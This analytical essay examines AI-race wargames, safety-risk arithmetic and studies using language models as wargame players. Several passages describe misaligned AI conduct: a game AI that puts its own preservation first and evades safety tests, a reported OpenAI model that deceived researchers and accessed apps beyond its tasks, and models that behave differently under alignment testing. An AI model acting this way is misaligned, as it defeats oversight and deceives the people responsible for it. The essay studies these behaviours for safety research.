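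| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 86% | 77% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 95% |

A safety standard that seems adequate for one developer may be too low when several deploy systems. If a government would accept a 10% risk of disaster from a single system, three developers would each have to reduce their risk to about 3.5% to keep the total at 10%.

Overall safety also depends most on the least safe system. Suppose two companies have systems that are each 95% likely to be safe, and a third has one that is only 50% likely to be. The chance that all three are safe is 45%. Making the first two systems perfectly safe would raise that chance only to 50%, while helping the third company make its system 70% likely to be safe would raise it to 63%. A company that wants a safe outcome may therefore do more good by giving its safety research to a rival than by making its own system safer.

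The game uses a separate die roll for each system, so their risks are independent. Real companies use similar methods and hire each other's researchers, so their systems could share a flaw. Suppose three systems are each 80% likely to be safe, but half of the 20% risk comes from a flaw that would affect all of them. The chance that all three are safe is then about 63%, not 51%. If the whole risk came from the shared flaw, the chance would be 80%. Separate rolls also leave out the harm that systems could cause by fighting or competing with each other, even if each is safe alone.

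It can also be unclear how many systems to count. In the China-led run of the AI Futures Project's game, thousands or millions of AIs had separate goals, but one participant estimated that the five largest groups controlled around 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. Most of the others could cause trouble or warn people, but not decide the outcome. Five would be a more useful number for the calculation than a million, particularly since copies of one model would share its flaws.

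### When one team should hold back

A team that holds back alone gives up its place among the winners but can't stop the others from deploying. Suppose three teams have systems that are each 80% likely to be safe. The chance of a safe outcome is 51% if all three deploy and 64% if one holds back. If all three waited a turn to raise each system's chance to 90%, the overall chance would be 73%. All three could therefore prefer a joint delay but still deploy because none of them trusts the others to wait.

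Holding back alone makes sense only if the team puts enough value on a good ending in which it doesn't win. Let winning be worth 1, a disaster be worth 0, and a safe outcome under somebody else's RTAI be worth *v*. If two rivals deploy and each system has a 0.8 chance of being safe, the team can expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 from joining them and 0.8 × 0.8 × *v* from holding back. The rivals' systems affect both choices equally, so the team should hold back if *v* is greater than 0.8, the chance that its own system is safe.

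The same comparison applies however many rivals are certain to deploy. A team whose system is 50% likely to be safe should hold back if losing safely is worth more than half as much to it as winning. A team with a 95% chance should deploy unless it values losing safely almost as much as winning. Players who never wait may think their own systems are very likely to be safe, or consider a rival's victory nearly as bad as a disaster. They may also be caught up in the competition after spending several hours trying to win.

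To prevent war, the facilitators recommend a promise that the losing side will keep its independence. Such a promise could also prevent some reckless deployments. If it made a rival's victory worth 60% of one's own, a team whose system was 50% likely to be safe should hold back. But a team whose system was 80% likely to be safe should still deploy, even though a race in which all three teams did so would have only about a 51% chance of ending safely. To stop teams with moderately safe systems from deploying, the promise would have to come with an agreement that everybody wait.

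### Playing the AI

The AI Futures Project's game begins with the leading company already using its AI to speed up research. A flawed system can therefore influence the design of its successor before anyone decides whether to release it to the public.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, played the AI in one run of this game and describes it in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (2025). A dozen people took part, with a facilitator from the *AI 2027* team. Players took roles such as US President and presidential chief of staff, and one man represented the entire AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, during which the AI became more capable, including at training more powerful AI.

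Adler began by rolling dice to determine the AI's values. The resulting character would put its own preservation ahead of doing what was right for humanity if it had to choose, though it was not evil.

An AI that would protect itself rather than help people could do well on most safety tests, because ordinary tasks would seldom force it to choose between the two. To find the problem, the company would have to make the AI believe that helping people would lead to its own destruction. If the AI recognised the test, it could still give the reassuring answer. The company's leaders might then deploy it believing the risk was small, whereas in Intelligence Rising the facilitator tells a team that its system may be unsafe.

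Adler points out that a human player can't devise the plans that a real superintelligence could. A human win in such a game is therefore weak evidence that people could control a real system. The games can also make control look harder than it would be, if their AIs are more persuasive than real ones.

In the China-led game, the AI's goals also included following its developer's specification, a document describing how a model should behave. The players used OpenAI's published version as a reference. The AI put principles such as human rights first and obedience to its system prompt (the standing instructions from its operator) second. When a power struggle broke out inside an American AI company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and wrote those instructions. So even if an AI reliably did what its operator wanted, deploying it could be dangerous for everyone else.

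A player in that game warned that an AI that follows its specification could become more dangerous after deployment. If it had undesirable values and was persuasive enough, the people who relied on its advice might rewrite the specification to match those values. In Intelligence Rising, one roll determines whether RTAI is safe, but a real system that passed every test at release could still become unsafe as people changed its instructions. A company would therefore need to keep testing the system and be able to withdraw it.

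The AI Futures Project reports that the AI in its game sometimes follows human intentions and is sometimes misaligned, but its short description doesn't include how often each happens or how often players try to delay. That isn't enough to tell whether players also refuse to wait, as they did in Intelligence Rising, when the AI can argue for its own release.

### OpenAI cancels a release

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model planned for October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). No team in Intelligence Rising had made such a decision. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarised a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to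 deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cited a New York Times report that the model had missed safety standards.

The decision shows that a leading company will sometimes accept a delay after a bad test result, even in a competitive market. But OpenAI had much less to lose than a team on the last turn of a race in Intelligence Rising, which may lose the whole game if it waits. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two related models, Sol and Luna, the week before, so customers could still buy a very recent product.

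OpenAI could also try again with a later model. In the meantime, a competitor with a better product might have taken some customers, but it would not have gained permanent power over OpenAI or the United States. A team that believes a rival's RTAI would give the rival such power has far more reason to ignore a bad test result.

OpenAI also had some commercial interest in safety. Gangwar reports that the company expected GPT-6.1 to be much better at handling tasks without human help. Customers would have less use for that ability if the model deceived them or opened their apps without permission. A player deploying RTAI has no customers to satisfy and may think that a risky system offers the only chance of winning.

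The evidence also differed in form. OpenAI had test results describing particular misconduct, and a standard to compare them with. A team in Intelligence Rising has a probability of failure but usually hasn't decided beforehand how much risk it will accept, so it must decide when it has the most to lose by stopping. A team that wrote down a minimum chance of safety in the first turn might find it easier to wait in the last, though it could still abandon the rule once a rival was about to finish.

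OpenAI chose and applied its own standard, and another company could set a lower one. Adler has argued that voluntary restraint is not enough. In April 2025 posts listed on Adler's newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, Adler proposed a minimum testing period for the most advanced AI and warned against relying on companies to compete over who is safest. If every developer had to test for the same length of time, a company would no longer fall behind just for being careful. The rule would have to cover foreign rivals too, or a government might waive it in the final stages of a race.

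A company that cancels a public release may also still use the model itself. For part of the China-led game, the leading company kept its best AI from the public, yet that AI ran on nearly half of the world's computing power and was far ahead of the others. In another post from April 2025, Adler pointed out that AI companies use their own models to help secure the systems those models run on, and called for them to monitor this internal use for signs of deception. To find out whether a company had held back a dangerous system, a government would need to ask what the system was doing inside the company, as well as whether customers could buy it.

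## What the games can and cannot show

OpenAI held back a model in September 2026, but no team in 43 games of Intelligence Rising held back its final system. The game may be too pessimistic about developers, or OpenAI may have had less to lose than the teams did. Choosing between these explanations requires looking at who wrote the game's rules, who ruled on the moves, who played and who recorded the results.

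### The organisers as judges

Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher designed and ran the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, ruled on most of the players' actions and, with one co-author, wrote the study. Small research projects often work this way, but it means that three people's beliefs about AI can affect the results at several stages. A facilitator who expects a hacked government to retaliate may give retaliation good odds, remember the war that followed, and recognise the same pattern in a colleague's recollections.

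Wargame specialists have long worried that adjudicators influence a game's outcome. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), a paper on what AI testing could learn from wargames, cites Stephen Downes-Martin's argument that adjudicators are "dominant players", though organisers treat them as impartial controllers. Downes-Martin proposes analysing their behaviour in the same way as the players'. For Intelligence Rising, this would mean logging every ruling, with the action, the odds, the dice roll and the facilitator's reason. Readers could then check, for example, whether Chinese attacks got better odds than American ones.

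The existing records don't allow such a check. The study relies on memory for the 26 games without a written form, and a game that ended in nuclear war is easier to remember than one in which four teams finished their safety research. The three facilitators could have corrected each other's mistakes when they compared answers, but they could also have influenced each other's memories. Gruetzemacher and colleagues published the study in *Futures* in February 2025, and reviewers could assess its reasoning but could not watch the games.

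RAND scripts both turns, so no one makes rulings that could be biased. But its analysts still have a lot of influence, because they write the scenario, take the notes and decide which issues count as key. Some of them also played in Robot Insurgency. When Smith and colleagues report that players wanted something, it is unclear whether the players said so or an analyst inferred it.

### Who was playing

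The appendix to the Intelligence Rising study sorts the 43 games by the kind of group that played. It lists no government groups, though three games appear under "Other", and individual officials may have played at a conference or a think tank. The finding that governments respond late therefore mostly describes how people outside government behave when they play the role of a government.

The five games at effective altruism conferences were much larger than the rest, so somewhere between a fifth and a half of all players took part in them.

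It is hard to say which way this would bias the results. People in that movement tend to take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously, so they might delay more readily than a typical official, which would make the absence of delays more striking. But they may also be more inclined to believe that the first advanced AI will give its owner control of the world, which makes losing the race look much worse.

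RAND recruited more people with government experience, but they were still a minority in Robot Insurgency. Its participant table separates principals, who had held the most senior posts, from other government staff.

| Run of Robot Insurgency | Current or former principals | Current or former government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Officials in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
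| First | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 2 of 14 |
| Second | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 3 of 13 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 1 of 12 |
| Fourth | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 11 of 11 |
| All four | 7 | 10 | 18 | 15 | 17 of 50 |

Only about a third of the players were current or former officials, and most of those sat in one room. This uneven mix matters less for views all four groups shared, such as the need to trace AI attacks faster. It matters more for the dispute over whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines, which came up in only two groups. Smith and colleagues do not say which two, so the dispute could have been among officials or among analysts.

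### Rules, choices and wishes

Published findings from these games mix what the organisers wrote into the scenario, what players decided to do, and what players said a government should have.

| Finding | Where it came from | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Companies pull ahead of governments | A rule of Intelligence Rising | The designers' view of companies and states |
| Rogue agents have spread worldwide within a week | RAND's script | RAND's choice of a crisis to rehearse |
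| Teams deploy despite a safety warning | Players' choices, in a game with no shared victory | How people respond to those incentives |
| War never improves the outcome | Players' choice to attack, then facilitators' rulings | Players' readiness to attack, and the facilitators' view of war |
| Washington needs a back channel to Beijing | Players' stated wish | What informed people think is missing |

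Some findings reflect both the players' choices and the game's design. In Intelligence Rising, state teams responded late partly because they could take only two actions a turn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also deliberately sped up AI progress in the game, which gave those teams less time to notice what they had missed.

Players in RAND's exercises have no budget, so a committee can ask for backup systems for finance, food and health care, shutdown switches, and a new team of AI investigators without giving up anything. The resulting list shows what players thought of, but not what they would buy first. Giving each group enough money for only three items would reveal its priorities. Intelligence Rising does make players pay for their actions, but its designers invented the prices.

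### Forty-three games without a delay

The deployment finding looks like the study's firmest. The earlier calculation, which treated the games as independent, suggested that similar teams would wait less than 7% of the time. By the statistical rule of three, if something never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. If all 43 games reached the decision, the limit is 3/43, again about 7%.

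The games weren't independent, though, because they shared three facilitators, who each presented the final choice in their own way. If one facilitator made waiting sound pointless, that facilitator's games would all lean the same way, and together they would provide less information than the same number of independent games. The calculations below assume that each facilitator ran a third of the games, and they use an invented correlation of 0.2.

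| Assumption | Independent observations | Highest plausible rate of delay |
|---|---|---|
| All 43 games are independent | 43 | 7% |
| Only the 17 games with written forms count | 17 | 16% |
| Games with the same facilitator are somewhat alike (correlation 0.2) | About 12 | 23% |
| Games with the same facilitator always end the same way | 3 | 63% |

The third row uses a standard correction, which divides the 43 games by 1 + (14.3 − 1) × 0.2, where 14.3 is the average number of games per facilitator and 0.2 is the assumed correlation between games run by the same facilitator. Nobody knows the true correlation, so the limit is above 7%, and perhaps well above it.

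The larger problem is that all 43 games had the same kind of victory conditions, and running more of them wouldn't solve it. Suppose players would delay half the time if they could share a victory, and almost never if they couldn't. A thousand games under the present rules would lower the limit to 0.3%, but they wouldn't test what happens when the rules change.

Real governments differ from the players in ways that confidence intervals don't measure. A president has lawyers, generals and allies, and will still be governing the next week, whereas players on their final turn may be twenty minutes from going home. League and Dawson (2026) warn in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that wargames give players a strong bias towards action that runs contrary to reality. Drastic action gives players an ending to the story they have spent four hours building, while waiting feels like an anticlimax.

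The finding also covers only the last decision. The study shows that knowing about the danger was not enough to make players stop under those incentives. It doesn't show that players reject delay altogether, because pauses earlier in a game often helped, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues.

### Finding gaps without predicting anything

A game that forecasts poorly can still be worth two hours of an official's time, because it can expose missing plans. If experienced people can't say who would decide which data centres to disconnect, there may be no plan for doing so, and somebody can check the next morning by calling the agency responsible. If the agency confirms the gap, it is real regardless of how likely a robot insurgency is. Sampling hardly matters for this purpose, because a single run is enough to find a gap.

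In defending RAND's method, Smith and colleagues argue that games are useful for exploring a problem when nobody yet knows which factors matter or how they affect each other. Building a forecast or a statistical model requires at least a guess at those relationships. Avin and colleagues made a similar case for Intelligence Rising in its early days, hoping that role-play would identify critical decision points, show where research was missing and help people agree on what a good future with AI would look like.

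Avin and colleagues still gave role-play games some predictive purpose, defining them as games in which people act realistically in order to predict a possible future if certain strategies are used. Such a conditional forecast is only as accurate as the facilitator's idea of what each strategy would achieve.

The search for gaps is also biased, because players look for what their scenario makes them need. A committee facing rogue agents will ask for ways to fight rogue agents. It won't notice that the government has no plan for an AI adviser that slowly makes every ministry's decisions worse, because nothing in the briefing suggests that problem. A need is more convincing when it turns up in very different scenarios. Players needed to be able to examine an AI system without relying on its developer in scenarios about a company's claim to have built AGI, an attack by rogue agents and a wave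 of cybercrime in Europe.

Finding a gap also doesn't settle how much to spend on closing it. To decide that, an official needs an estimate of how likely the crisis is, which the game can't provide.

### Rehearsals as evidence of danger

Lawson thinks people often mistake a game for an estimate of how likely a disaster is. In Lawson's account, debates about cybersecurity have followed the same pattern for thirty years. Experts describe a catastrophe as inevitable, assume the public will panic, and predict that Washington will act only afterwards unless it is frightened into acting sooner. Journalists then report that serious people are rehearsing the disaster, and readers take the rehearsal as a reason to expect it.

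The phrase "the day after" became famous through a 1983 television film about nuclear war. 100 million Americans watched it, and President Reagan credited it with helping to change his views. RAND then borrowed the phrase for its exercises, including one about devastating Iranian cyberattacks. Lawson, writing in October 2026 during an actual war with Iran, observes that cyberattacks had so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

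The old exercise was meant to help officials prepare, so one disappointing cyber campaign doesn't prove it was a waste of time. But Lawson is right about the logic. RAND chose the loss of control over AI as a subject because people describe the potential harm as very large, though Smith and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how the risk would appear. RAND would have had the same reason to run the exercise whether the true chance of such an attack was 1% or 30%, so its decision to run one is almost no evidence of which figure is right. The hundreds of runs since show that officials and experts want to play, but they are also almost no evidence of how likely an attack is.

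In the first turn, two Robot Insurgency groups also worried about public panic, an assumption on Lawson's list. No player represented the public, and nothing in the exercise could have shown the groups that people would stay calm.

Lawson mainly criticizes AI companies, which can use a frightening scenario to win over members of Congress, and compares such exercises to marketing. The comparison fits RAND less well because RAND doesn't sell AI. However, donors to the work behind Robot Insurgency included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both long-standing funders of research on catastrophic risk from AI. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings, but their money may still affect which crises RAND has time to rehearse.

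Lawson still wants governments to plan, and approvingly quotes Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is indispensable. A reader can accept both points by separating the two kinds of evidence. The Hugging Face intrusion really happened, so it is evidence that AI agents can attack a company without anybody ordering it. Robot Insurgency suggests which plans a committee would lack if something much worse happened.

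### Whether playing changes anyone's mind

The designers of Intelligence Rising made it mainly to teach, so the fairest test might be what players learn. CSER describes an evaluation with surveys before and after play, and said papers would follow shortly. In 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed the evaluation, by Mani and colleagues, as forthcoming, but no results seem to have appeared by December 2026. The clearest documented change of mind is among the facilitators, who grew more afraid of a war over AI. They had seen dozens of games, while most players see only one.

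*On Capturing the Narrative* (2026) describes a wargame about manipulating social media, played by 108 student teams from 18 Australian universities. Before the game, 256 students answered a survey, but only 83 answered the one at the end, which limits what the surveys can establish.

Losing two thirds of the respondents can make a small effect look large. Suppose that 40% of the players in a game changed their minds, and that these players were twice as likely as the rest to fill in the second form. Then 57% of the completed second forms would come from people who had changed their minds. Comparing each person's answers before and after the game, as the Australian study did, removes some distortions but can't supply the missing answers of people who left.

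The other study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), surveyed people at a public event at Harvard, not players of a game, and matched the answers that 89 of them gave before and after it. Their average estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI was 50.5% before the event and higher afterward. The share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

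If an evening lecture can produce that shift, a similar one after Intelligence Rising wouldn't show that playing added anything. To test that, organisers would need to assign some volunteers to the game and others to a talk of the same length on the same material, then question both groups again some months later. They would also have to decide what counts as success, since a player who leaves more frightened has not necessarily learned anything true. Better measures would be whether players could name the decisions a government would face, or whether an official who took part had since written one of the missing plans.

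### Language models as players and judges

Some researchers hope to use AI to make up for the shortage of players. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) introduced Snow Globe, a system in which language models play the teams and another model moderates. The software ran a tabletop exercise about an AI incident in less than a minute, while a small group of people might take twenty minutes or more.

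Hogan and Brennen also ran a crisis between two invented countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, 20 times under each of three conditions. When both leaders had instructions to avoid war no matter what, fighting broke out once. When one leader had those instructions and the other would accept war to reach a national goal, it broke out four times, and when both would accept war, it broke out 14 times. The jump to 14 is too large to be luck, but chance alone would produce a gap at least as big as the one between one and four about a third of the time. They caution against putting much faith in the raw probabilities but think repeated runs can reveal what causes what.

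By 2026 the dispute had shifted to why AI players start wars. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in charge of opposing states in a series of nuclear crises. League and Dawson report that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of Payne's simulations. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), threats were more likely to provoke escalation than to make the other side yield, and models under pressure sometimes reduced their violence but never made concessions or withdrew.

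League and Dawson also expected escalation, but at first they didn't get it. Their game had two AI-led states, Red and Blue, with nuclear weapons and a border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own goals and avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red extra tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again found a way out. The two sides started using nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

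Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie had blamed the models' training data, which they said contained much writing about coercion and deterrence and little about backing down. League and Dawson suggest that the assigned objective may matter more than the model, but they do not claim to have proved it. They ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in more than the objective, since players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. Testing four versions of one game, with and without an assigned objective and with and without a menu, would help considerably to separate the explanations.

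If the objective turns out to be the cause, that would strengthen the suspicion that victory conditions cause some of the wars in Intelligence Rising.

It is less clear that AI players can stand in for people. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites findings that models can be more aggressive than national security experts, and that rewording or rerunning a prompt changes their decisions. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), which compares human participants with several models, the choices in one round of economic measures against China ranged from sanctions on Communist Party members to halving exports of semiconductor technology. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that in simplified AI races, leading models adopt more extreme policies than people do and differ less from one another. A thousand runs with such players would produce precise statistics about how those models behave,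 but not necessarily about how people would. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) explicitly does not claim that its models mirror human decision-makers or states.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran every simulation in English and asks whether the cultural associations of another language, such as Japanese, would make a model more restrained. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports the effect described in its title, which makes a model's good behaviour in an experiment harder to trust.

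A better reason to include AI players is to study AI. League and Dawson expect governments to use these systems for advice on national security at every level. If they are right, an exercise in which each minister has an AI adviser would be more realistic than one without, and a model's tendency to escalate would be a useful finding rather than a flaw in the simulation.

AI judges bring different problems. Snow Globe's moderator receives the players' plans and an instruction to combine them into a story of what happens next, with unexpected consequences. Hogan and Brennen found that at its worst it repeated itself or made up plans that no player had proposed. A software judge isn't subject to fatigue or favouritism, and it can rule on every run in the same way. But if it overrates cyberattacks, it will do so in every run, and the consistency will make the error look like a finding. *Thumb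 on the scale* cites a working group on wargame validity that lists reliance on one or a few adjudication techniques among the barriers to a useful game. The group defines the opposite of a valid game as one that "appears valid and deceives ...".

### A better experiment

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested one part of the AI race with human players. They played in pairs and chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development brought faster progress and a higher immediate payoff, but each unsafe choice added to a player's own risk of disaster. The researchers capped that risk at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and kept all other conditions the same.

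Players chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. Their position in the race seemed to matter more than their general attitude to risk. These results came from exploratory analyses rather than the comparison the researchers had planned, so they need to be replicated. Still, they fit what the Intelligence Rising facilitators saw, and they did not depend on anyone's judgment about events such as whether an invasion succeeded.

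Such experiments are clear, but two people pressing buttons for small payoffs are very different from a cabinet. A study of Intelligence Rising could be more realistic and keep some of that clarity. Organisers could write out the last turn of a game, with a finished system that has a 60% chance of being safe and a rival close behind, and ask teams to play only that turn. Half the teams, picked at random, would have the usual victory conditions, while the others would also be able to win together. Every facilitator would read the same text, including an offer to wait.

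Judges who had not designed the game and didn't know which result the organisers hoped for would rule on anything the rules left open. Two judges could rule on each case separately, and the organisers could rotate the pairs so that no one person's view of war or of China shaped the whole study. High agreement between judges would be only partly reassuring, because people with the same training can make the same mistake. It would also help to record why each team waited or didn't. Downes-Martin considers players' reasoning more valuable than their decisions, and deploying because a team trusts its safety tests is very different from deploying because it is losing.

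Such a study would be large but feasible. If 5% of teams wait under the usual rules and 30% wait when they can share a victory, the organisers would need 30 to 40 games under each set of rules, or 60 to 80 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 43 full games took almost four years, but a single scripted turn might last half an hour, so a conference with enough rooms could host a dozen in an afternoon. Organisers could use language models to check the wording for ambiguous rules beforehand, as long as the results they counted came from human players.

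RAND could run the same kind of comparison on Robot Insurgency. It could give randomly chosen groups the ability to trace the attack quickly, record every group's first recommendation, and compare how many groups with and without that ability threatened China. RAND would also need to spread officials and analysts evenly across the two conditions to separate the effect of better information from the effect of who was playing.
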